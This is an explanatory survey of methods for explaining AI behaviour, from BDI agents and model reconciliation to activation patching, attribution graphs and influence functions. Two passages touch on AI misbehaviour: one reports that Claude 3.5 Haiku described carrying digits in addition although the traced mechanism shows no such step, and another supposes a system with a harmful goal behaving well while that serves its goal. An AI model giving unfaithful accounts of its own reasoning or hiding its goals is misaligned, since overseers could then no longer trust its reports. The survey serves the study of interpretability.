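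| Valuings | The choices at which another option was open | It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. |

The algorithm leaves out "it wanted coffee" because "it wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative. It also leaves out conditions that the agent's earlier steps brought about. For example, an agent that walked to the shop and bought coffee there would not give "it was at the shop" as a reason for buying it.

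The algorithm takes the desires and beliefs from the tree and from a record of which conditions held at each choice. The preferences are less reliable because the basic version infers them from the choice itself. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the algorithm concludes that it preferred the kitchen. If the program had picked at random, that preference would be an after-the-fact rationale. Programmers can avoid this by recording in the tree what makes one option better than another.

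To answer "Why did you take your own card instead of your colleague's?", the algorithm leaves out the goals that apply equally to both actions. Both serve the goals of getting kitchen coffee and getting a staff card, so those goals cannot explain the difference. The algorithm finds the lowest goal that the two actions share and drops everything above it. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Asking why it did not go to the shop would leave all six factors, because those two courses of action separate at the top of the tree. If the person names no alternative, the algorithm works out the answer for every action that could have replaced the actual one and combines the results.

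Explaining why an agent did not do something takes more than a record of what it did. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* points out that a program can log which of its components selected an action, but an action that never happened leaves no entry. Either the log has to include the alternatives, or the explaining program has to explore how the missing action could have happened.

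The cause of an action may also lie outside the plan tree. Winikoff imagines an investigator who asks a self-driving car why it didn't stop for a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. Follow-up questions reveal that it gave priority to avoiding the surrounding cars because its image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages. The car reported its planner's reasons faithfully, but the cause that matters most to the investigator is the recognition failure, and the image-processing module has no reasons to report.

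### How people responded to BDI explanations

Winikoff generated 1,000 random plan trees to compare the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew longer.

Winikoff then recruited adults online and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenes about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 for the analysis.

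Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). The drone result is weak evidence, given how many comparisons the study made. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of their explanations. At the end, all participants compared both versions for each scene. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenes and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

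In one scene where participants preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. Its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why it did not toss the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suspects that participants had not thought of tossing. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, and the filter had removed this fact.

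Without an explanation, participants' median trust was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from their trust with either kind of explanation. In two scenes, people without an explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read the full explanation. But both machines behaved sensibly throughout, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people notice a mistake. Participants also reported how well they understood the system, but the study did not test whether they could predict what it would do next.

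### Correcting the person's picture of the task

An agent's reasons may make no sense to someone who misunderstands the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because it might otherwise topple over. To deliver a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. An onlooker who doesn't know about the risk expects it to drive off as soon as it has picked up the block, so she sees the tucking as unnecessary.

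The robot plans with a model, M_R, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of every action. The onlooker has a different model, M_H. The robot's plan π is the cheapest in M_R but not in M_H. Chakraborti and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of corrections that changes M_H into a new model M′. The explanation is complete if the plan is now the cheapest:

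C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here C(π, M′) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and C*(M′) is the cost of the best plan in that model. Every correction must agree with M_R. The target explanation is the smallest complete set of corrections.

If all actions count equally, Fetch's four-step plan is worse in the onlooker's model than her own three-step plan. Her model needs only one correction, which is that driving requires a tucked arm. With that correction, her plan no longer works and the robot's plan is the best available. A program can find the correction by starting from her model and searching through possible changes until the robot's plan comes out best.

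Because corrections must agree with M_R, the robot can't persuade the onlooker with a falsehood, such as that it drives faster with its arm tucked. But later information can overturn even a true explanation. The onlooker still doesn't know that driving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If she later learns only the first of these facts, the robot's plan will look wrong again, because in her model none of its steps lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can overturn it. To make its explanation monotonic, the robot would have to add that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

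Model reconciliation gives a precise form to two of Miller's findings about everyday explanation. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), it is contrastive because the corrections make the plan preferable to its alternatives, and selective because it uses as few corrections as possible. It also has a weakness, according to the survey, because several sets of corrections may be equally small but people do not value them equally.

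A larger difficulty is that the robot has to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has her model in the same formal language as its own, and that she can work out the best plan as well as it can. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an alternative in which the planner turns her question into a constraint on the planning problem. If she asks why Fetch doesn't leave its arm out, the planner adds the constraint "never tuck the arm" and plans again. It finds no plan that delivers the block, which answers her question without the robot having to guess what she believes.

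### Splitting a decision by kind of reward

A program that learns how to act may have neither a plan tree nor a list of preconditions. In reinforcement learning, a designer attaches numerical rewards to outcomes, and the program learns from experience which actions bring more reward. Many such programs estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and choose the action with the highest value. Saying that an action had the highest value is then accurate but uninformative, because the same explanation fits every choice.

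The explanation improves if the designer keeps different kinds of reward apart. The program learns a separate estimate Q_c for each kind c and adds them up to make its choice:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing two actions separately on each kind of reward. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through a long corridor or a crowded lobby.

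| Kind of reward | Corridor | Lobby | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| Battery use | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −5.0 | +4.5 |
| Noise near patients | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.7 | +1.3 |

The robot takes the corridor. The corridor's advantage in avoiding collisions (4.5) outweighs its combined disadvantages (3.5), even without counting noise. A short explanation can therefore leave out noise: the robot chose the corridor because it expects fewer collisions there, although the delivery will be later and use more battery power.

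These numbers are faithful because the program used their sum to choose an action. They depend on a designer having divided the reward into kinds that people understand. They also reflect the robot's expectations, which may be wrong. If the lobby is empty at night and the robot has not learned this, the table accurately explains a bad decision. The table also doesn't show which features of the scene made the robot expect collisions.

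### Summarising what a policy does

A policy is a rule, often a learned one, that selects an action for each situation. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, explained policies without using any internal values. Their system observes a robot's controller and records which actions it takes in which situations. Programmers supply yes-or-no tests, each paired with a phrase such as "a part is on the belt". The system can then answer fixed types of question, including when the robot does something and why it did not do something.

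To answer a "why not" question, the system compares the present situation with those in which the controller usually takes the missing action, and looks for a short combination of tests that separates them. A factory robot asked why it has not inspected anything might answer that it inspects when it detects a part on a moving belt, and that it detects no part now.

Such an answer helps a worker predict what the robot will do, and the system composes it without an analyst. But the regularity it summarises may not be the cause of the robot's behaviour. If a warning lamp always lights up when a part arrives, the observations fit "I inspect when the lamp is on" equally well. Only an experiment that presents the lamp signal and the part separately can show which one the controller responds to. The summary also contains no purpose, so a worker cannot use it to predict what the robot would do if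 something blocked its usual action.

### Goal-driven self-explanation

Each of these methods relies on plans, planning models, kinds of reward or descriptive phrases that people wrote beforehand. *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis supervised by Kristinn Thórisson at Reykjavík University, lists four requirements for a system to explain tasks it has learned for itself. The system must acquire and use knowledge of causes, inspect and revise its own knowledge, estimate how confident it is in each piece of that knowledge, and reason from what it knows to new conclusions.

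Rörbeck treats explaining as a task with its own goal, such as giving the other person a fact they lack. A good explanation meets that goal and holds up when tested by experiment. For example, if a door failed to open because it was locked, it should open once someone unlocks it.

The thesis describes AERA as a promising candidate. This program learns many small models, each linking a cause to an effect. It uses them to reason forwards from causes to predictions, and backwards from a goal to actions that would achieve it. In one simulation, AERA controls a robot arm and has the goal of getting a sphere to position 15. Working backwards, it sets the subgoal of having the hand at position 0, and from this derives the command to move the hand by −25. Retracing these steps explains the command by the subgoal and the subgoal by the goal. The links are faithful because AERA used them to choose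 the command, and nobody had to write them by hand.

However, people retraced the steps, using a program that displays them. Rörbeck concludes only that it is "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if it had that goal.

A system that explains itself also has to recognise when someone needs an explanation. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) outlines a framework for this. A car that leaves the motorway, for example, may be avoiding a traffic jam, looking for petrol or arriving at its destination. The framework monitors the car and its passengers, detects a question or unusual behaviour, looks up possible causes in a model, and words the answer for the recipient. In one version, engineers write the model as a tree of causes, so the car can explain only the situations they foresaw.

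Progress since then has been slow. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that most proposals remained conceptual, few researchers had built working systems, and the field had no standard way to evaluate them.

### Why a responsible person needs the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people responsible for a decision need to know a system's reasons. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert makes the final decision on job applicants after a program has ranked them. The program ranks April, a Black woman, low because of a hidden bias. Herbert rejects her because he has good grounds to trust the program.

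Their argument relies on a common condition for moral responsibility, that a person must be in a position to know what she is doing. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that cited her old college, hobbies and postcode could make him suspicious enough to check for discrimination.

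The case is harder when Herbert disagrees with the program. Suppose he puts April among the best three applicants because of her grades, languages and experience abroad, and the program does not. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so it would be arbitrary to follow either the program or his own judgment. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it agrees with him and undermines his responsibility when it doesn't. He could go by the program's track record, but a track record is hard to establish in hiring and does not help if his own is just as good.

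To resolve the disagreement, Herbert has to compare his reasons with the program's. They may differ about the facts, such as how much relevant experience April has. They may also agree on a fact but weigh it differently. If April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, the program might count this against April, while Herbert, if he is unscrupulous, might value her well-connected family. A list of weights and activations would not reveal either kind of disagreement.

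Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a program's reason if it plays the right part in producing the recommendation, even if the information is false or the program is not aware of its reasons. They admit that a neural network may have no reasoning process to report, or one that people cannot access or understand. To deal with this, they propose building a simpler model that gives similar recommendations for similar applicants, and taking the reasons from that model.

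This remedy weakens their argument, because two models can agree on most applicants for different reasons. If the simple model relies on April's short work history while the network relies on her postcode, Herbert will still not know that he is discriminating. The argument supports giving him only the reasons the system acted on.

### Does a trained network want anything?

In a BDI agent, "it wanted kitchen coffee" refers to an entry in the tree that the program ran on, but a trained network has no such entry. The bank's credit network doesn't seem to have a goal of its own, since it only turns an application into a number and has no other route to try if something blocks it. It is less clear whether language models have goals of their own when they work as agents, choosing one step after another towards a goal in their instructions.

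In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model saw a whole grid as text and had to move through it to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. It therefore passed Heider's test of finding another way to the same end when an obstacle appears.

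The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. "It wanted to reach the goal" therefore explains most of its moves but not all, and a single move doesn't show whether that explanation applies.

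On one view, a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour, so "it wanted X" is true or false like any other causal claim. The best argument for this view is that different goals can lead to the same actions. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system with a harmful goal might behave well for as long as good behaviour served that goal. People would most need a correct explanation in that case, but one based on the system's conduct would be wrong.

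The researchers looked for evidence inside the model with probes, small programs that learn to read information from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, which on average placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. About 82% of the model's moves were the best available on this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right on the map. Some failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal.

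The evidence has limits. The real grid accounted for about 87% of the moves, more than the recovered map did. And finding the goal's location with a probe does not show that the model is trying to reach it, since a model trying to avoid that square would need the same map.

Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior, however it works inside. People understand each other and their pets this way, without knowing anything about neurons. Predictions based on these goals can also turn out wrong. For example, someone who thought the model wanted to reach the goal square would have predicted that it would fetch the key to the locked door.

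This approach has to separate a lack of purpose from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it fully used its abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it could only measure imprecisely. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

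Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each skill separately and simulating the combined result. In spring 2025 they tested eight models, all long since overtaken, and most scored below 1. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The score can be used to qualify an explanation, for example that a model built a tower because it was pursuing height, but not as hard as it could have. The score applies only to goals the experimenters specify, so it can't be used to discover a goal nobody thought to test.

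In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that measurement can show only how well a particular description of a system's goal fits, not that the goal is an objective property of the system. For example, a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese or an end to its hunger, and it would make the same run in each case. Looking inside the mouse may not settle the question, because a system can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. The mouse might also find the cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.

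To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence because, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the classifiers may be at fault. Arghal and colleagues had more success by reading a model's activations while it worked on a task.

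The problem of the mouse's exact goal is more serious, but it is manageable when the question is contrastive, because the goal has to be only as specific as the question. If someone asks why the mouse turned left rather than right, "the food was on the left" is a good answer whether the mouse wanted cheese or any food. The distinction matters once someone asks what the mouse would do with bread, and an experiment with bread can answer that. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept goals as practical heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They argue mainly against people who expect to find a goal inside the system.

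The useful reading is enough to explain a particular action where someone has changed the situation and the reading predicted the result, as with the locked door. It is not enough for situations that nobody has tried, where two goals that have always led to the same actions may lead to different ones. To explain behaviour there, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal states to find out which ones produce it. Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the model or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. A probe can therefore read information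 at a point in the network where changing that information does not affect the model's behaviour.

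## Tracing the causes of behaviour in a trained network

To find out what produced a network's behaviour, researchers change the input, the activations or the training data and check whether the behaviour changes too. They need such experiments because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms.

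### The smallest change that flips a decision

If the bank tells the customer that it would have approved her request at a lower balance, it gives her a counterfactual explanation. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an ideal one alters the input as little as possible. Let x be the customer's file, f the network's decision and d a measure of the distance between two files. A program then searches for the file x′ that solves this problem:

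minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = "approve"

The program only has to run the network on altered files, so it doesn't need access to the weights.

Which counterfactual the program reports depends on how the designers define distance. Suppose the bank's network would have approved the customer's request if she had used 70% of her limit instead of 92%, or if her account had been four years old instead of one. To compare 22 percentage points with three years, designers can divide each change by the amount by which customers typically differ. If that is 25 points for balances and five years for accounts, the distances are 0.88 and 0.6. The program therefore reports the age of her account, which she can't change. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) notes that the closest counterfactual may not be plausible or possible to act on. The 2017 paper suggests giving people several counterfactuals,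 but there is no settled rule for how many or which ones to give.

The wording of an explanation also affects whether a person can act on it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a contrastive explanation, which requires only one example of a changed result, from a closest-world explanation, which covers all the nearest inputs that change it. "A different balance could have changed the decision" is true as long as one balance would have changed it. A customer who hears only this might pay her balance down to 80% and be refused again. "At 70%, we would have approved your request" gives her a figure she can rely on.

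Even then, she can conclude only that this network would approve a file identical to hers except for the balance. If she borrows elsewhere to pay off the card, other entries in her file may change. The bank may also have retrained the network by the time she applies again. The counterfactual also doesn't show why the network responds to balances, or whether high balances cause people to default.

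### Dividing the output among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. One widely used share is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. It averages what an input adds to the output over every order in which the inputs could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

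Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have the customer's values and all others have typical values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose the bank's network uses only the account's balance and age. It computes a 3% risk of default for a typical customer, 5% with this customer's balance alone, 4% with her account age alone, and 9% with both.

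| Order | Added by the balance | Added by the account's age |
|---|---|---|
| Balance first | 5 − 3 = 2 points | 9 − 5 = 4 points |
| Age first | 9 − 4 = 5 points | 4 − 3 = 1 point |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

The two shares add up to 6 points, the difference between her risk and a typical customer's. She can conclude that, under this way of dividing the difference, her balance contributed more than the age of her account. A typical balance would lower her risk by 5 points, from 9% to 4%, which is more than the balance's 3.5-point share. The two figures differ because a high balance adds more risk when the account is new, and the Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between the two inputs.

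The shares also depend on the baseline. The same network and the same file could produce different shares if the bank compared the file with those of customers it had recently approved. The shares also do not show what would have changed the decision, which is why *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) classes Shapley values as more descriptive than counterfactuals. People easily misread the shares as advice.

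### Copying an internal state from one run to another

Counterfactuals and Shapley values treat the network as a box with inputs and outputs. Activation patching tests causes inside it. To find where a language model represents the state that a city is in, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and record its answer, Austin.
2. Run it on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and save the activations that lead to the answer Sacramento.
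3. Run the Dallas sentence again. At one layer and one word, replace the activations with those saved from the Oakland run, and let the model compute the rest as usual.
4. Check whether the answer changes to Sacramento.
5. Repeat this for other layers and words.

If the answer changes to Sacramento, the copied activations contain something that causes the difference between the two answers. If it stays the same, the model may also hold the same information elsewhere. This may be why Arghal and colleagues could change their model's moves on the grid only by replacing activations in all layers at once.

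A poorly chosen second input can make a wrong explanation look right. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, looked for the carried 1 inside a Llama model doing addition. When only one of the two sums needed a carry, patching seemed to locate the carry in the model's middle layers. But the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so patching may have located that digit instead.

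For example, 36 + 52 = 88 has no carry, and 36 + 59 = 95 has one. If a patch from the second sum changes the first answer to 98, it may have copied the carry or the tens digit 9. A patch from 17 + 25 = 42 distinguishes the two, because copying the carry would still give 98, whereas copying the tens digit would give 48. When the researchers used random second sums like this one, the supposed carry failed the test completely. They concluded that they had probably found the tens digit.

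### Building an attribution graph

Patching shows where a difference is stored, but not how the model gets from one internal state to the next. Individual neurons don't help much, because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate part of a language model's computation. The second network uses a very large number of units called features, of which only about a hundred are active at any word. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

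The imitation is imperfect. For a small test model, its best version predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of cases. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt by adding error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze the model's attention, which determines the earlier words it draws information from. The effect of one active feature on another then becomes a simple product:

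A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

A feature's contribution to another feature's input is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. Together, these contributions form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weakest ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

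For the Dallas sentence, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin", with another connection directly from "Dallas" to Austin. Because a graph describes the imitation, it provides only a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis on the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland sentence, the model answered Sacramento.

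Other evidence suggests that such graphs are roughly accurate in showing which parts of a model matter most. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to three image generators and compared each graph's predictions with the effect of removing single parts from the original model. The median rank correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

### How a model added 36 and 59

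In the best-known case, a model's account of its own behaviour did not match the trace. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, saying that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

The attribution graph showed two main routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other route worked out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. No 1 had to be carried from the ones to the tens, because the estimate already included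 it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing features in the model. Without the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. The features that estimated the size of the sum hardly changed. When the researchers instead suppressed the approximate-size features, the route for the last digit still worked.

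One result matched this explanation less closely. If suppressing "ends in 6" makes the model treat both numbers as ending in 9, suppressing "ends in 9" should make it treat both as ending in 6 and answer 92. It answered 91, though the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The same table entry was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the prompt didn't ask for a sum. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The mechanism is unlikely to be an artefact of one graph, because it correctly predicts the result of an experiment in such a different setting.

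The model might have used the school method in the conversation and the other method for the bare sum, so Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation. They found the same features. The model's explanation was therefore a rationale. The model was right that 6 + 9 played a part, but the carrying it described does not appear in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which they think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add independently of those explanations. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

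The finding concerns short sums that an older model answered without writing out steps. A model that writes out its steps may really use the school method. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined written solutions to 101 longer additions and found 195 statements that explicitly added a carry from an earlier column. If the model uses such a statement to work out the next digit, the carry helps produce the answer.

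A model's mistakes are weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong additions and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's fitted one of two slips in the school method. One slip is misaligning the digits. The other is carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. But a model that only roughly estimated whether a column exceeded 9 would also confuse 9 with 10, so the errors alone can't show which method a model used.

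### Which training examples shaped the behaviour

The model learned to add in this way during training, and the trace does not show why. The most direct way to test a training example's effect is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect without retraining.

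Let θ be the network's weights, L(z, θ) its error on training example z, and f(θ) a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of a particular answer. The influence of z is the rate at which f would change if z counted slightly more in training:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on z fastest. Training on z moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H describes how sharply the average error on all the training examples curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the change larger in directions where it would raise that average error only a little, and smaller where it would raise it a lot. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) shows how much the resulting change in the weights strengthens the behaviour. A positive influence means that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the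 behaviour.

Suppose a bank's model predicts default risk using only the average default rate of ten past customers. One of them defaulted, so it predicts 10%. With the usual squared error, the defaulter's influence is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Removing that customer takes away a tenth of the total weight, so the influence formula gives a fall of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points, to 1%. The recalculated average is 0%. The estimate is only close because it extends the effect of a tiny change in weight to the removal of a whole example.

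The formula's errors are larger for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the training error and that this error curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that networks usually violate these assumptions. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for a language model.

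In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided these approximations by working backwards through every step of one training run to calculate each example's effect. They tested the method by removing random 1% portions of the data and retraining. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they trained to follow instructions, the predicted changes in error correlated with the actual ones at 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the order of the data and all other random choices fixed, so their predictions concern one specific model, which is usually what someone asking for an explanation wants to know about.

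The calculation requires a separate pass back through training for each behaviour. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed by combining several behaviours in one pass and estimating the influences on each from the combined results.

Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the influence scores became too large for the computer to represent. After the researchers limited the scores' growth, the correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99.

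Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual pieces of training text hardly carried over to another run with different random choices, but the effects of whole categories were more stable. The models had to solve problems that combined addition and multiplication in an order missing from their training data. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when the researchers deleted the worked examples from part of the training, and 148 when they deleted the same amount of random text instead. It is therefore safer to attribute what a model learned to a category of text, such as worked examples, than to one particular example.

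Correct influence scores may still identify examples that people find irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the text that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from that text. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed text. Depending on the method and the pattern, the best results ranged from 30% to 86% for grammar, and reached at most 35% for facts. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, the most influential sentences for the models trained on Wikipedia mostly mentioned only one of the two names. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

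Rewriting an influential training example may change a model's behaviour even if removing the example does little. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to look for the examples that most affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour strongly and in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples. The scores identified examples that mattered but did not reliably predict what their original answers contributed.

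Researchers can also trace an internal mechanism back to its training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. The most influential training examples included highly repetitive text, such as computer markup. Induction heads formed later when the researchers removed the most influential examples, up to 10% of the data, and earlier when they duplicated those examples. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. But all the models eventually developed induction heads of similar strength, so these examples explain when the heads formed but not why they formed at all.

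### Does a mechanism answer "why"?

On one view, tracing a mechanism only describes in more detail how a model works. It divides the step from "36 + 59" to "95" into smaller steps, and dividing those again would not explain why the model gave that answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method. Because they freeze the model's attention, their graphs show what information moves from one word to another, "but not why the model moved that information."

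The opposing view is that an intervention that changes the behaviour has identified a cause, and that a cause is a reason why something happened. This fits Miller's account of explaining why, except that the researchers made the change instead of imagining it. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the answer changed from 95 to 98.

The addition case raises several why-questions, and neither view is right about all of them.

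| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why 95 rather than 98? | The features for a final 6 were active. | Suppressing them gave 98. |
| Why 95 rather than 85? | The other route put the sum near 92. | The graph, with experiments that broadly support it |
| Why does the model estimate the size of the sum instead of carrying? | Something in its training favoured this method. | Nobody has traced it. |
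| Why did it say that it carried the 1? | It probably learned the explanation from text. | A hypothesis that nobody has tested |
| Why is 95 correct? | Adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens gives 95. | Arithmetic |

The causal view is right about the first two questions. The contrast also determines which causes belong in the explanation. Many active features in an addition graph represent only that the prompt contains numbers. Suppressing them might well spoil the answer, but they would be active whether the model was about to answer 95 or 98, so they can't explain the difference. An intervention therefore explains why the model gave its answer only if it produces the alternative that the person has in mind.

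The sceptical view is right about questions about why a model learned what it did in training. A more detailed graph of how the model added 36 and 59 would not show why it learned to add that way. Influence functions estimate how training data shaped a model's behaviour, but their best results so far come from small models or limited stretches of training.

The last question is a request for a justification, and the model's explanation is a good justification, false only as an account of what the model had done. A child who wants to check the answer should use the school method.

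### The work people still do

All of these methods rely on people to turn a "why?" into an experiment by choosing the prompt, the part of the output to explain and the alternative to compare it with. As the search for the carried 1 showed, a bad choice can produce a clear result that supports the wrong explanation. Tracing behaviour back to training data also requires them to choose a method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

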